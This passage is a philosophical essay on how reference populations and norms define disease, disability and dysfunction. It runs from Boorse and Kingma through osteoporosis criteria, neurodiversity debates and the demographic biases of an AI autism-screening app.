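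It may help to read Boorse's words as a single phrase. *On the Limits of Kingma's Critique* (title shortened) similarly objects that Kingma's argument about uniformity commits a decomposition fallacy by assuming that what is true of a whole is true of its parts. Boorse's own examples suggest how the whole phrase could work. Men and women have some different organs with different functions, and a child's skeleton grows while an adult's does not. A heavy drinker's liver has the same function as other men's but performs it worse. One could therefore require that members of a separate class have different functions, and refuse a separate class to people who perform the same functions less well.

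This test excludes the drinkers without first calling them ill. It would also give a reason for making pregnant women a separate class, since a pregnant body does things that no other body does. *Defending the disease view of pregnancy* objects that Boorse's approach becomes circular if one creates such a class to avoid calling pregnancy a disease, but a reason based on function is not circular. The test would reject sexual orientation as a class and so favour Boorse over the XST. Kingma could still ask why this test, rather than another, should decide who is ill.

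The test also has trouble with old age. A woman of 74 remembers, hears and walks with the same organs as a woman of 30, only less efficiently. She would therefore belong in the younger woman's class for those functions, and much of ordinary ageing would count as disease. Boorse rejects this and treats old age as a stage with its own standards, but he admits that he cannot explain why medical authors sometimes list its normal effects as diseases. So the most promising factual test fails to support one of his own classes, which memory tests routinely use.

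### Whether the choice depends on values

Even if no fact picks out the class, the choice might not rest on anybody's values. Kingma quotes Boorse's 1997 reply to critics who said that his choice of goals was evaluative. Choosing wood over concrete for a house is an evaluative choice, he wrote, but that does not make the concepts of wood and concrete value-laden. She expects him to say the same about reference classes. On that view, a theory with different classes would describe something other than health, and medicine could have been interested in that instead.

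Kingma accepts the comparison but denies that it rescues the theory. A builder can give a reason for choosing wood, perhaps that it is cheap. A gay man who is told he has a disease can likewise ask why doctors should use a concept of disease that includes him, when one with an extra reference class would not. Replying that the first concept contains no values does not answer his question.

Werkhoven (2020), in *Health and Reference Classes*, describes another analogy that Boorse offered in 2014. One theory defines a mare as an adult female horse and another as an adult female mammal. To decide whether a pig is a mare, we have to choose between the theories, and we can do so from how people use the word, without valuing or disliking pigs. Werkhoven defends Boorse's side but finds this reply unconvincing. Anyone who knows English knows that mares are horses, but knowing the word "disease" does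 not tell anyone whether homosexuality is one. Boorse could appeal to how doctors use the word, but critics would answer that this usage reflects doctors' values.

Werkhoven's own reply to the charge of circularity is better. He distinguishes what a definition means from how we justify it. Philosophers test theories of causation against clear cases of cause and effect, and nobody calls that circular. Boorse may likewise test his classes against clear cases of illness, because a reader can understand "statistically normal function" without already knowing who is ill. This answers the charge against the definition, but it helps less with homosexuality, because a disputed condition is not a clear case.

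Werkhoven denies that people classify conditions as healthy or diseased according to what they dislike. He cites Boorse's evidence that people can welcome a disease and dislike a healthy trait. Naturalists, who think health is a matter of natural fact, can say that clear cases of illness share some factual feature and that the right reference classes are the ones that capture it. Boorse's theory is also simpler than the XST, but Werkhoven concedes that simplicity cannot settle a choice between two theories that disagree about only one contentious condition.

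For that situation, Werkhoven proposes that a condition cannot define a reference class if it makes sense to ask whether the condition is a disease, because answering that question requires comparing people who have it with people who do not. This rules out short-sightedness and sexual orientation. Species and sex can define one, because it would be odd to ask whether being a parrot or a woman is unhealthy. Werkhoven is less sure about age, but observes that we usually ask whether someone is healthy for a person in their forties, not whether being in one's forties is healthy.

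The rule checks whether belonging to a group is a disease, but the practical dispute is often about a trait that is common in the group. Race would pass because being Black is not a disease, yet a doctor still needs to know whether the smaller lungs that the old equations treated as normal for Black men were the result of injury. Being 75 also passes, but the rule doesn't settle whether the memory loss or thin bones common at that age are diseases.

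Hershenov (2020), in *A naturalist response to Kingma's critique of naturalist accounts of disease*, responds to a wider version of her challenge, which covers the choice of survival and reproduction as the goals that define function as well as the choice of reference classes. He denies that naturalists need circular, arbitrary or value-driven reasons for either choice. But Boorse had already conceded in 1977 that an organism's highest goals are partly indeterminate and depend on the biologist's interests, and he took survival and reproduction from physiology textbooks. Once a biologist has chosen a goal, whether a part contributes to it is a fact. Kingma finds the same pattern in the reference classes, where a choice is followed by a fact.

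### Whose bones are normal

Boorse has also replied that rival reference classes exist only in philosophers' minds, because doctors do not use them. Osteoporosis, which weakens bones so that they break easily, is a counterexample, and he has acknowledged that it is a problem for his view.

Doctors measure bone density with a scan and report it in grams per square centimetre. Density falls with age in almost everyone. Since 1994 the World Health Organization (WHO) has defined osteoporosis in older women as a density at least 2.5 standard deviations below the average for young adults. Doctors call the number of standard deviations from that average a T-score, which is different from the T-score used in psychological tests.

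Take a woman of 75 whose hip bone has a density of 0.55. The averages and standard deviations below are invented.

| | Compared with young women | Compared with women of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean density | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Standard deviation | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Her deviation score | −2.6 | −0.9 |
| Density at the −2.5 cut-off | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Women of 75 below the cut-off | 21% | 0.6% |
| Osteoporosis? | Yes | No |

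Boorse's theory requires comparing a woman's bone density with that of other women her age. The WHO compares it with that of young women instead, because age norms hide fracture risk. If old women's bones are generally weak, a woman can be typical for her age and still be likely to break a hip.

In 2007 the WHO made white American women in their twenties the standard for men of 50 and over too. Men usually have larger bones, which give higher readings. Suppose young men's bone density averages 0.93 with a standard deviation of 0.14, and an older man and an older woman both measure 0.57. Compared with young men, the man would score −2.6 and have osteoporosis. Compared with young women, both would score −2.4 and neither would have it. Men and women with the same measured density have about the same risk of fracture, so many specialists thought it unreasonable to diagnose one and not the other.

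Doctors use age norms for children, but *Reference-Class Problems Are Real* (Binney, 2024) shows that these norms also involve choices. Besides age and sex, doctors may adjust for puberty, bone age, body size and muscle mass. Binney argues that they calibrate these adjustments using what they already know about health and disease.

In a hypothetical case, a 13-year-old girl who has not reached puberty has less dense bones than her classmates. If she is a late developer, comparing her with girls at the same stage of puberty correctly shows that her bones are normal. If she is late because she has been starving herself, the same comparison hides the damage. The doctor has to know whether her lateness is healthy before deciding whether to adjust for it.

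A naturalist can answer that thin bones are a risk and not a disease. Boorse makes a similar distinction about the appendix, which can become inflamed but is not itself a disease. That answer would preserve his theory, but it would mean that the WHO's definition of a major disease does not define a disease. He has also suggested that old age may not be a proper stage of human life. If young adulthood is the last stage, young adults are the correct reference class for everyone older. But then menopause would be a disease, as he recognises, and the suggestion does not explain why doctors compare men with women.

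Doctors first decided to prevent fractures because they judged that broken hips are bad for people. Data on who breaks bones then gave them good reasons for the standard they chose, so the case does not show that doctors pick whatever standard they like.

Schramme (2014), in *Christopher Boorse and the Philosophy of Medicine*, distinguishes two ways a theory can be value-laden. It is internally value-laden if its content requires evaluations, for example because it defines disease by its effect on well-being. It is externally value-laden if a purpose outside the theory determines how people develop it. A bone-density score does not mention well-being, so any values in it are external. Kingma's later work locates values in a similar place. According to Amoretti and Lalumera (2021), in *Wherein is the concept of disease normative?*, she separates everyday usage and the analysis of concepts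 from two further steps, which are making dysfunction something one can apply and justifying how that is done. The choice of a reference class belongs to these last two steps.

### The same argument about software

Suppose a company sells software that scores fluency by the share of speaking time a person spends silent. Adults in general average 20 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5. Adults who stammer average 32 per cent, with a standard deviation of 8. A woman who stammers is silent for 30 per cent. Her z-score is +2.0 among adults in general, so she pauses more than about 98 per cent of them. Among adults who stammer it is −0.25, so she pauses less than about 60 per cent of them.

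Both figures are correct, and the recording doesn't determine which one the software should report. As with a norm sample, the developer can choose only by considering what the score is for and which mistakes would be worse, and that requires a value judgement. If the software then prints "disfluent", that label depends on the judgement as much as on the recording.

Boorse's theory gives a developer less support than it gives a doctor for treating normal function as a fact. Neither a bank's 50 best employees nor the students who sit the same exam are a natural class of uniform functional design. No one knows what hesitating before a gamble typically contributes to survival and reproduction, so the theory gives no basis for judging whether hesitating more is better or worse. Memory and lung function fit the theory much better. *Justificatory explanations in machine learning*, a paper on documenting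 how key concepts drive design decisions, sets out Boorse's theory as an account of health. A developer who adopted that account would have to name the function the software measures and compare people only within their own age and sex. Many systems in this field would not meet these requirements.

Kingma grants that once the reference classes are settled, Boorse's theory can be applied without appealing to social judgements. The same is true of software that computes a deviation score. Anyone who uses the same data and formula will get +2.0 for the woman who stammers, whatever they think of stammering. But the label still depends on other choices after the population is settled. Somebody has to decide whom to recruit to represent that population, and the Brazilian dementia study shows that leaving out people with depression can change the standard. Somebody also has to decide whether long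 pauses, short ones or both count as worse. For a kidney, Boorse's goals would determine which deviations count as worse, but a fluency score has no such goal built in.

Someone also has to choose the cut-off, which Boorse himself calls a convention. The calculation is a matter of fact, but most labels a system might give a person based on it depend partly on that choice.

A developer can fairly say that a score describes a deviation without condemning it. Boorse says something similar when he calls homosexuality a disease and denies that it is bad, and brain researchers make the same point about their maps of deviations. A linguist who compares people who stammer with other speakers out of curiosity has chosen a reference population without deciding that stammering is a fault. The same defence does not work for a label such as "Not Recommended", which is advice to an employer.

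It also limits what the score can justify. If a z-score of +2.0 does not mean the woman's speech is bad, it is not a reason to reject her for a job either, unless the employer has evidence that, for example, her pauses prevent customers from understanding her.

More data does not remove the need for a value judgement. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a related difficulty in estimating probabilities. A woman's chance of breaking a hip may look different depending on whether we group her with women, with smokers or with people of 75. The paper argues that making systematic predictions about many people at once, with tools from statistics and machine learning, helps to mitigate this problem. This is promising for bones, because doctors can check predicted fractures against actual ones. But such a model estimates how likely a fracture is, not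 whether a bone is normal. Somebody also still has to choose which outcome to predict. Software that predicts a therapist's diagnosis may rank speakers differently from software that predicts customers' complaints. The value judgement moves from the choice of reference population to the choice of outcome, where it is easier to see.

Kingma's third premise is probably too strong as a general claim, because men and women differ in function as a matter of fact, and heavy drinkers do not differ from other men in that way. The replies do not defeat a narrower conclusion, that choosing a reference population is a value judgement whenever the result affects how somebody treats the person. Facts can show which population suits a purpose, but not which purpose to have. This is true of both the WHO and a software company, but it does not make their choices arbitrary. The WHO can defend comparing old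 men with young women by pointing to fractures, and the company should give the woman who stammers a reason of the same kind. Even a good reason would not show that her stammer is a defect, and some philosophers, such as Wakefield (2014), call a condition a disorder only if it involves harm as well as dysfunction.

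## When a difference counts as a defect

A deviation score shows how unusual a person is in a reference population. Calling that person "impaired" or "disordered" claims more than that. Four claims are easy to confuse: that a trait is rare, that it is a dysfunction (some part of the body or mind fails to do what it is supposed to do), that it harms the person who has it, and that it is a disability. Here are the usual judgments on each claim for five traits.

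| Trait | Rare? | Dysfunction? | Harmful? | Disability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-handedness | About one person in ten | No | Slightly, with right-handed tools | No |
| IQ of 130 or more | About 2 per cent | No | Usually not | No |
| Short sight | Not in many countries | Yes, the eye focuses in front of the retina | Little with glasses, a lot without | Rarely, with glasses |
| Deafness from birth | About one baby in 1,000 | Yes, in the ear or its nerve | Disputed | Yes in law, though some deaf people disagree |
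| Autism | Roughly 1 to 3 per cent | Disputed | Varies from person to person | Often |

A norm sample can show how far a score is from the mean, but that distance alone doesn't make the difference a defect. IQs of 130 and 70 are equally far from the mean, but only the lower one can lead to a diagnosis of intellectual disability. Before making that diagnosis, clinicians also look for difficulty with everyday skills, which IQ scores don't measure.

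A common trait can still be a defect. In parts of East Asia most young adults are short-sighted, so a student with perfect eyesight would be unusual in a norm sample of school leavers there. Hearing loss in old age is also common, and it can be a disability.

Some dysfunctions do no obvious harm. *The Misguided Veneration of Averageness in Clinical Neuroscience* cites a study of more than 1,000 people aged 50 to 66, in which brain scans showed unexpected abnormalities in 22 per cent. The paper also reports that about 1 per cent of people have never been able to form mental pictures. It is unclear whether this is a dysfunction, because these people seem to manage most tasks by other means.

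A difference in the brain is not enough to show a defect either. *Dyslexia*, a paper arguing that the condition is not a disorder of brain development, points out that the brains of good and bad readers must differ somehow, since their reading does. The same is true of good and bad singers. To show that a brain is abnormal, a researcher needs a separate standard for how the relevant part of the brain should work.

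### Bodies and barriers

The medical model attributes a disabled person's disadvantages to something wrong with their body or mind. Gamester, in *Swamp Disabilities*, describes it as the view that disabilities are biological dysfunctions of the individual's body. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability*, hardly anyone defends the model explicitly, but doctors and philosophers often adopt parts of it without thinking when they overlook how a person's surroundings contribute to these disadvantages.

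The social model attributes much of the disadvantage to those surroundings. The Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation, a British group, wrote in 1976 that "it is society which disables physically impaired people". It distinguished impairment, a feature of the body, from disability, the exclusion that society adds. *Is Autism a Mental Disorder According to the Harmful Dysfunction View?* (Bošnjak, 2023) gives the example of Rijeka, Croatia, where most buildings lack ramps and lifts. On the social model, this is why wheelchair users cannot get in.

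The social model of disability has two versions, which lead to different remedies. In one, disabled people are a minority who suffer discrimination, like an ethnic minority, and the remedy is civil rights law. In the other, people vary more than the designers of buildings, schools and jobs allow for. For example, a lecture hall may have only right-handed desks even if nobody dislikes left-handed people, and the remedy is to provide different desks, because a law against prejudice would not help left-handed students write.

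Critics object that strong forms of the social model ignore the impairment itself, since no ramp relieves chronic pain. Defenders reply that the model only reserves the word "disability" for exclusion and does not deny that impairments can hurt. This makes the model consistent, but someone still in pain after every barrier is removed has a problem that the model barely addresses.

The cause of a disadvantage does not determine the best remedy. A city could print every sign in enormous letters for short-sighted people, but glasses are cheaper and work better. Conversely, someone with a real impairment may gain more from a change at work than from any treatment.

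The social model also does not rule out calling a trait a dysfunction, as the philosopher Robert Chapman points out in an interview with Aftab (2022), *Neurodiversity and the Social Ecology of Disability*. We can remove barriers for people with dementia and still agree that dementia is an illness. A software company could likewise accept the social model's account of barriers and keep labelling autistic speech as dysfunctional.

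### Dysfunction and harm together

Jerome Wakefield's harmful dysfunction theory is the best-known way to combine biological and cultural criteria for disorder. Under this theory, a condition is a disorder only if an internal mechanism fails to perform its natural function, meaning the effect for which evolution selected it, and the failure harms the person by the standards of their culture.

Wakefield bases a part's function on evolutionary history, whereas Boorse bases it on what the part typically does now. A short-sighted eye therefore counts as dysfunctional under Wakefield's first test even where most people are short-sighted. His second test can make deafness a disorder in one place but not in another. On the American island of Martha's Vineyard, hereditary deafness was common until the late nineteenth century, and in some villages nearly everyone could sign. Deaf islanders worked,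 married and socialised like their neighbours. If the islanders did not see deafness as a misfortune, it may not have been a disorder there, although it would have been one in Boston.

Many philosophers dislike this result. Rachel Cooper objects that a whole society can be wrong about whether a condition is bad. Bošnjak adds that the test is too vague for hard cases, because Wakefield says only that harm is what a culture judges negatively.

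A bigger problem with the dysfunction test is finding evidence of what a trait evolved to do. There is little doubt about what hearts are for, but nobody knows what evolution selected small talk to do, or whether small talk was selected for at all. The philosopher Somogy Varga argued in 2011 that Wakefield must in practice infer the designed response from what most people do. If so, the test again relies on the norm sample, now as evidence of what evolution selected for, and a minority way of behaving will tend to look like a broken mechanism.

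A condition can also be harmful without any mechanism having failed. A child who grows up amid violence may become aggressive and distrustful, which could be a useful adaptation there. As an adult in a peaceful town, the same person may keep going to prison. Under Wakefield's theory, this person would have no disorder, but some critics think psychiatrists should be able to diagnose one.

Autism is the hardest case for the theory. The psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen argues that epilepsy and severe learning difficulties, which often accompany autism, are disorders but not part of autism. Wakefield, David Wasserman and Jordan Conrad replied in 2020 that autism is too varied to have an essence separable from these problems. They had some sympathy for treating the mildest forms of autism, but not the others, as normal variation.

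Bošnjak accepts most of their reply but rejects the general verdict on milder autism. He would decide case by case, according to whether and how the condition harms the person. This fits the evidence better, because two people with the same diagnosis can have very different lives. On his view, a score alone can't show that someone has a disorder, since the same score could accompany a disorder in one person and not in another.

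Judging harm case by case raises the question of whose account to believe. Greenberg (2025), reviewing a 600-page collection of essays on Wakefield's theory, objects that the collection leaves out survivors of psychiatric institutions and the scholars and activists of the "mad pride" movement, the people the debate affects most. It is hard to see how anyone could judge the harm without their testimony, though it would not show what evolution selected a mechanism to do.

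### Against normal function

In *Against Normal Function* (2000), the philosopher Ron Amundson denied that biology supports dividing people into those who function normally and those who do not. His argument relies partly on the difference between how well people do something and how they do it. A wheelchair user may cover a mile faster than most people walk it, and a blind person may read Braille fluently. Amundson thought that people often mistake an unusual way of doing a task for doing it poorly.

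In 1942 the Dutch anatomist E. J. Slijper described a goat that had been born without usable forelegs and had learned to hop upright on its hind legs. Its bones and muscles had adjusted to the body it had, rather than to the typical body plan of its species.

The difference between how a person does something and how well they do it matters for any AI system that scores behaviour. Software that counts eye contact measures how someone listens. To measure how well they listen, it would have to check what they understood.

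Still, the goat would have moved better with four good legs, and some conditions leave no other way to do the task. Boorse emphatically rejects Amundson's conclusion. Even Chapman, who shares much of Amundson's outlook, considers anencephaly, in which a baby is born without most of its brain, an inherent dysfunction. Amundson's argument is a good reason not to treat every unusual method as a failure, but it is much weaker support for the claim that nothing in biology ever fails.

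### Disability as a difference

In *The Minority Body* (2016), Elizabeth Barnes argues that a physical disability does not by itself make someone's life worse, whatever biologists conclude about function. She compares it with being gay, which can bring much misery in a hostile society but is not a misfortune in itself. She accepts that a disability can rule out particular goods, such as enjoying an orchestra if you are deaf. But she argues that no life contains every good, and people don't generally think men are worse off overall because they can't become pregnant.

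Her main evidence is what disabled people report about their lives. In 1999, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger published interviews with 153 disabled people and found that about 54 per cent of those with serious disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent, which is much higher than outsiders tend to expect. The other 46 per cent did not, and the figures cannot show how much of their trouble came from barriers.

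One objection is that if deafness is no worse than hearing, it should be acceptable to make someone deaf. Barnes answers that it is wrong to alter anyone's body without consent, and that such a sudden change is hard on a person even if life afterwards is just as good. Forcibly changing a person's sexuality would be wrong for the same reasons. Her answer is weaker for newborn babies, who have no old habits to give up. She can still object to the interference, but the same objection seems to apply to an operation that makes a deaf baby hear, which most hearing parents would want.

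Barnes also needs to say which conditions are disabilities, since she cannot define them as harms. She counts someone as physically disabled if their bodily condition is included by the rules the disability rights movement uses to decide whom it stands up for. Critics ask what happens if those rules are bad. Presumably the movement has reasons for including some conditions and not others, and those reasons seem a better basis for a definition than the movement's decisions.

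By contrast, Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu define a disability as a stable trait that makes a person's life go worse in the circumstances, not counting the effects of prejudice. Their definition does not depend on normal function, so even a very common trait could be a disability. On their view, a contented deaf woman whose only troubles come from prejudiced employers has no disability, while Barnes would say she has one but is not worse off because of it.

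Both sides can agree on every fact about this woman's life. The better definition depends on what it is used for. A doctor deciding whom to treat might use Kahane and Savulescu's, but an anti-discrimination law that used it would fail to protect the woman, because prejudice is her only problem. American disability law avoids this gap by also covering people whom others merely regard as impaired.

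### Neurodiversity and the good of the group

In the 1990s autistic people began to meet online and to object to being described as tragic departures from normality. Judy Singer, then a sociology student, used the word "neurodiversity" in her 1998 thesis to suggest that differences between minds might be valuable in the way that differences between species are. The movement that grew around the word calls people neurotypical if their minds work as most people's do, and neurodivergent otherwise. People with ADHD, dyspraxia and bipolar disorder have since joined the movement.

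Nelson (2019), in *Understanding autism*, notes that people have described autism as a disorder, a disability and a form of diversity. We tend to think that doctors should treat disorders, that everyone should respect diversity, and that disability calls for some of both. Activists mostly described autism as a disability or a form of diversity, but Chapman thought they lacked a theory of function to replace Boorse's and Wakefield's. Without one, critics could say that autism was a dysfunction whatever activists felt about it.

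Chapman's ecological model takes its idea of function from ecology, where biologists ask what an organism contributes to its ecosystem. In this model, a mental trait is functional if it tends to help a person or a group persist, and dysfunction is a clash between a person and their surroundings or group. The same trait can therefore be a handicap for the individual and useful to everyone else. Chapman's example is the climate activist Greta Thunberg, who has said that being autistic helped her campaign. Indifference to social pressure may have made school harder for her but improved her activism.

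In an invented example, a publisher's typical proofreader finds 80 of the 100 errors in a text. Typical proofreaders read in much the same way, so they all miss the same 20. An autistic applicant finds only 60 errors, but 15 of them are among those 20. Two typical proofreaders together find 80 errors, while a typical one and the autistic applicant find 95. A test that scored applicants individually would rank the autistic applicant last, even though they would add the most to the publisher's team.

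There is less real evidence for benefits of this kind. Chapman cites studies in which work teams and company boards with more varied ways of thinking performed better or were more creative. These studies measured variety in thinking styles, not the presence of autistic colleagues. A 2019 study by Ishani Aggarwal and colleagues found that a team's collective intelligence rose with variety only up to a point, after which communication suffered.

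Another difficulty with the theory is that someone has to choose the group. The traits that help a software firm persist may not help a family, and a group can persist by treating some of its members badly. Chapman admits that the model also needs reference classes and cannot draw an exact line between function and dysfunction, but thinks this matters less than it does for Boorse because the model does not use the line to sort people into well and ill.

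Usefulness to a group is a risky basis for respect, since many people are not especially useful to anyone. Chapman insists that disabled people have the same rights and value regardless of what they contribute. Fellowes (2024), in *Neurodiversity, Liberal Capitalism, and Self-Understanding*, reports that Chapman's later book *Empire of Normality* is more sceptical about arguments based on usefulness. Being good with computers, for example, is a strength only in an economy that pays for it.

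### Misunderstanding in both directions

If dysfunction can lie between people, the unusual speaker need not be at fault when a conversation goes badly. Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argued this in 2012 and called it the "double empathy problem". Psychologists had long described autistic people as poor at reading other minds. Milton pointed out that non-autistic people are also poor at reading autistic minds, but because they are the majority, nobody diagnoses them with a deficit.

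Several experiments support him. In a 2016 study, Rosanna Edey and colleagues asked autistic and non-autistic adults to move triangles around a screen to act out states such as mocking or coaxing. Non-autistic viewers understood the autistic people's animations less well. In 2017 Noah Sasson and colleagues showed observers brief samples of autistic and non-autistic people. The observers liked the autistic people less within seconds and were less willing to talk to them. The difference disappeared when observers read only transcripts of the people's speech, so the bad impression came from voice, face and manner.

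Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested conversation more directly in 2020. They told a story to one person, who told it to the next, along a chain of eight. All-autistic chains kept as many details as non-autistic chains, and mixed chains lost details faster. This is what Milton would predict. But the study had only 72 participants in nine chains, and in the group's 2025 version, with 311 people, the mixed chains passed on the story about as well as the others.

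The larger study weakens the claim that autistic and non-autistic people communicate badly with each other on a simple task. It doesn't support the older view either, because the autistic chains did as well as the non-autistic ones in both studies. It also doesn't affect the evidence on first impressions. All these experiments recruited adults who could follow instructions and mostly spoke fluently, so we can learn little from them about autistic people who do not speak.

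An AI system that scores social skill from ratings by non-autistic observers would learn their impressions. If the observers misread autistic speakers, the score will attribute the misunderstanding entirely to the speakers.

### Calling pathology by its name

Boorse has dismissed what he sees as a refusal "to pathologize the pathological on political grounds". In a 2019 essay, the neuroscientist Moheb Costandi similarly described the neurodiversity view as at odds with science. Both worry that activists start from the goal of reducing stigma and work back to a claim about biology.

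This is a fair complaint about some activists. The autistic scholar Nick Walker has compared the idea of a normal brain to the idea of a master race. Fellowes, who is also autistic, answers that researchers can use averages, and that the mistake is thinking "normal" means "good". He adds that calling neurodiversity "natural" proves nothing, since tooth decay is natural too.

When Boorse calls a condition pathological, as he does with homosexuality, he does not mean that it is bad. If everyone used the word that way, an autistic person could accept it without much concern. But most people do not, and a diagnosis can affect schooling, work and how strangers behave, so activists have a reason to contest the word. They still need an argument about function to show that the word is false rather than harmful.

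Costandi and other critics also say that the movement speaks mainly for articulate people who need little help. The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, divides autism into three levels according to how much support people need. People at the third level have minimal social interaction, often do not speak and have great difficulty coping with change. Their parents may find talk of valuable diversity insulting.

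Chapman replies to Aftab that the social model implies more support for people with high support needs, not less, which answers the charge of neglect. Chapman also mentions non-speaking autistic writers who defend neurodiversity, notably Mel Baggs, whom doctors had labelled severely autistic, and says that nobody has surveyed the views of people with high support needs. This second point is weaker, because someone who can write an essay is unlikely to be typical of people who cannot communicate at all, and no survey will reach them.

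Not all articulate autistic people agree with the movement. Fellowes regards his own autism as a mental illness, and objects that Walker would attribute this view to prejudice he has absorbed against himself. He thinks people, autistic or not, understand themselves less well than they suppose. This is a reason for caution about anyone's testimony, including his own, but he says it gives psychiatrists no special authority.

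In many countries a diagnosis entitles people to therapy, extra time in exams or money, so someone who stops counting as disordered may lose that help. Chapman shares this concern in a later interview, *A Materialist History of Pathology and Neurodiversity*, published by Psychiatry at the Margins. Calling a condition an illness brings treatment, and calling it a disability brings adjustments at school or work. People who reject both words risk losing recognition, and the most disadvantaged lose most. Chapman therefore describes autism as a disability and depression as an illness, largely because a cure for autism is unwelcome while treatment for depression is welcome.

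When the World Health Organization revised its classification of diseases, it moved gender incongruence out of the chapter on mental disorders but kept it in the classification, so that transgender people could still get medical care. A state could go further and give help according to what a person finds difficult, whatever the cause. It would then need to measure the difficulty against either a fixed requirement or a reference population.

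Bošnjak thinks the movement has tied two separate things together. One can consistently believe that autism is a disorder and still demand equal rights and fight stigma, as we already do with epilepsy. Whether this approach would work is an empirical question.

### The case against the average

*The Misguided Veneration of Averageness in Clinical Neuroscience* (2023) applies many of these arguments to cognitive tests. The psychologist Graham Pluck argues that evolution has no ideal level of ability, because brains use about a fifth of the body's energy and a trait that helps in one setting may do harm in another. One of his examples is APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease in old age. In Brazilian shanty towns, it seems to protect small children against diarrhoea and parasites, and so may help their minds develop.

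The example shows that a variant can have both good and bad effects, but not that those effects are equally welcome. Alzheimer's disease still harms an old woman, even if the same variant kept her alive earlier in life.

Pluck's practical complaints are stronger. A long series of tests flags healthy people as abnormal, just as a brain map with many regions does. *The Misguided Veneration of Averageness in Clinical Neuroscience* cites research in which most healthy people who took 20 or more tests had at least one score more than one standard deviation below the mean.

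Norm samples can also be unrepresentative. More than a quarter of the adults in the norms for one version of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which measures flexible thinking, were airline pilots. The norm samples for the Wechsler intelligence tests left out people with colour blindness, which affects about 7 per cent of men, and people taking medication for mental illness, who make up about 17 per cent of American adults. On the Boston Naming Test, the same performance can fall at the 2nd percentile in one set of tables and the 50th in another.

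Pluck cites a study of homeless young Americans that classed 64 per cent as cognitively impaired because they scored more than one standard deviation below the national mean. He says this is exactly what one would expect from comparing poor people with a richer population, but his figures don't fully support that. He also reports that homeless adults average about one standard deviation below the mean, which would put only 50 per cent below that cutoff if scores were normally distributed. Repeated testing or real impairment could explain the rest.

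These are mostly arguments for better averages. Pluck thinks age norms work well, and he wants to compare poor people with others of the same background, which is norm-referencing with a different population. He also recommends estimating what a patient could do before an illness. In one common method, the patient reads aloud irregular words such as "yacht", a skill that often survives early dementia, and a formula derived from a norm sample converts the result into an expected score.

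Averages have a bad reputation in brain research for a separate reason, which is that studies often compare a group of patients with a group of healthy people. *How Mean is the Mean?* describes a study of autistic adults in which averaging brain images across people and trials gave quite different results from the single trials. *Replicating extensive brain structural heterogeneity in individuals with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder* found that patients with the same diagnosis differed from one another far more than the group averages suggested, so the averages were of little use for describing any one patient.

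That study's remedy was a normative model, which gave each patient a separate deviation score. *The Normative Modeling Framework for Computational Psychiatry* presents such models as a way to draw conclusions about individuals, and *From big associations to big practices* argues that they should become the default in research on personality and the brain. A good norm also describes how widely people vary, which makes its users less likely to mistake the average for the only healthy value.

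An average can be useful even to people who deny that the trait is a defect. Hospitals test newborns' hearing by comparing their responses with those of other babies. Hearing parents who learn early that their daughter is deaf can start signing with her in her first months, when she is beginning to learn language, whether or not they consider deafness a misfortune.

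## Automated autism assessment

Doctors diagnose autism from behaviour, because no blood test or brain scan can detect it. They watch how a child plays and responds to people, ask the parents about early development, and compare the child with others of the same age. Some AI systems now measure some of this behaviour from video, sound or eye movements. *Emerging information technologies across the autism service and prevention continuum*, a review from September 2026, reports accuracies from about 62 to 100 per cent, depending on the data and the setting.

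As with other systems that score people, a child's result depends partly on which children the developers used for comparison.

### How SenseToKnow learned to detect autism

SenseToKnow is a tablet app from Duke University that shows toddlers short films while the tablet's camera records their faces. In *Early detection of autism using digital behavioral phenotyping*, Perochon, Di Martino and colleagues (2023) describe how they built and tested the app.

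1. The researchers recruited 475 children aged 17 to 36 months at routine check-ups in four clinics. During the films, somebody standing behind the child called the child's name three times. Afterwards the child popped bubbles on the screen with a finger.
2. Software turned each recording into 23 numbers, such as the share of time the child faced the screen, the share spent looking at a person instead of a toy, and the delay before the child turned on hearing the name.
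3. Psychologists evaluated most of the children who scored high on a parent questionnaire or whose parents or doctors were worried. For the others, the researchers checked medical records up to the age of four. This gave them 49 autistic children, 98 with a developmental or language delay but no autism, and 328 whom they called neurotypical.
4. A program built decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about the 23 numbers, to separate the autistic children from the neurotypical ones. It learned from four fifths of the children and classified the rest. The team repeated this with 1,000 sets of trees and averaged the predictions.
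5. The team chose the cut-off at which sensitivity and specificity added up to the highest total.

The reference population is therefore 328 toddlers, few of whom had raised any concern. The researchers could not fully evaluate them all, so a few may have had undetected autism. The reference group was also almost four months younger on average than the autistic group, and 86 per cent came from families with a university degree, compared with 55 per cent of the autistic group. Age probably doesn't explain the results, because the app did about as well within narrower age bands. The researchers do not report results by education level.

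The app flagged 43 of the 49 autistic children (a sensitivity of 87.8 per cent) and cleared 265 of the 328 neurotypical ones (a specificity of 80.8 per cent). The researchers counted the result as inconclusive for 66 of these 377 children because fewer than 80 per cent of the predictions agreed.

The app wrongly flagged 13 of the 28 neurotypical Black children, compared with 44 of the 255 white ones. The true rate for Black children is uncertain because the sample is small, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for their specificity, about 36 to 70 per cent, is well below the 82.7 per cent for white children. The training data may have included too few Black toddlers to capture how much their behaviour varies, or the app may track darker faces less accurately. Sensitivity was similar across races, as Perochon and colleagues emphasise, but it doesn't measure how often the app wrongly flags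 neurotypical children.

### Autism or any unusual development

An app that learns to separate autistic toddlers from typically developing ones might be detecting unusual development in general. When the Duke team compared the autistic children with the 98 who had delays, specificity fell to 74.6 per cent. Catherine Lord and a co-author later raised this concern in a commentary on the app.

Aikat, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Digital phenotyping captures autism-associated behaviors in preschool- and school-age autistic children*, tested the app with 183 children aged three to eight. Of these, 53 were autistic, 48 had ADHD, 41 had both conditions and 41 had neither. Autism was associated with 21 of the app's 23 measurements and ADHD with none, after adjusting for age and the number of comparisons. The children with both conditions did not differ from the other autistic children on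 any measurement.

This is good evidence that the app does not simply detect ADHD. It is weaker evidence that the app detects autism specifically, because the autistic children also had lower developmental scores and the study did not adjust for this difference. A child who understands less of a film may look away for that reason alone. The study also reports no new sensitivity or specificity, so it does not show how many children with ADHD the app would wrongly flag.

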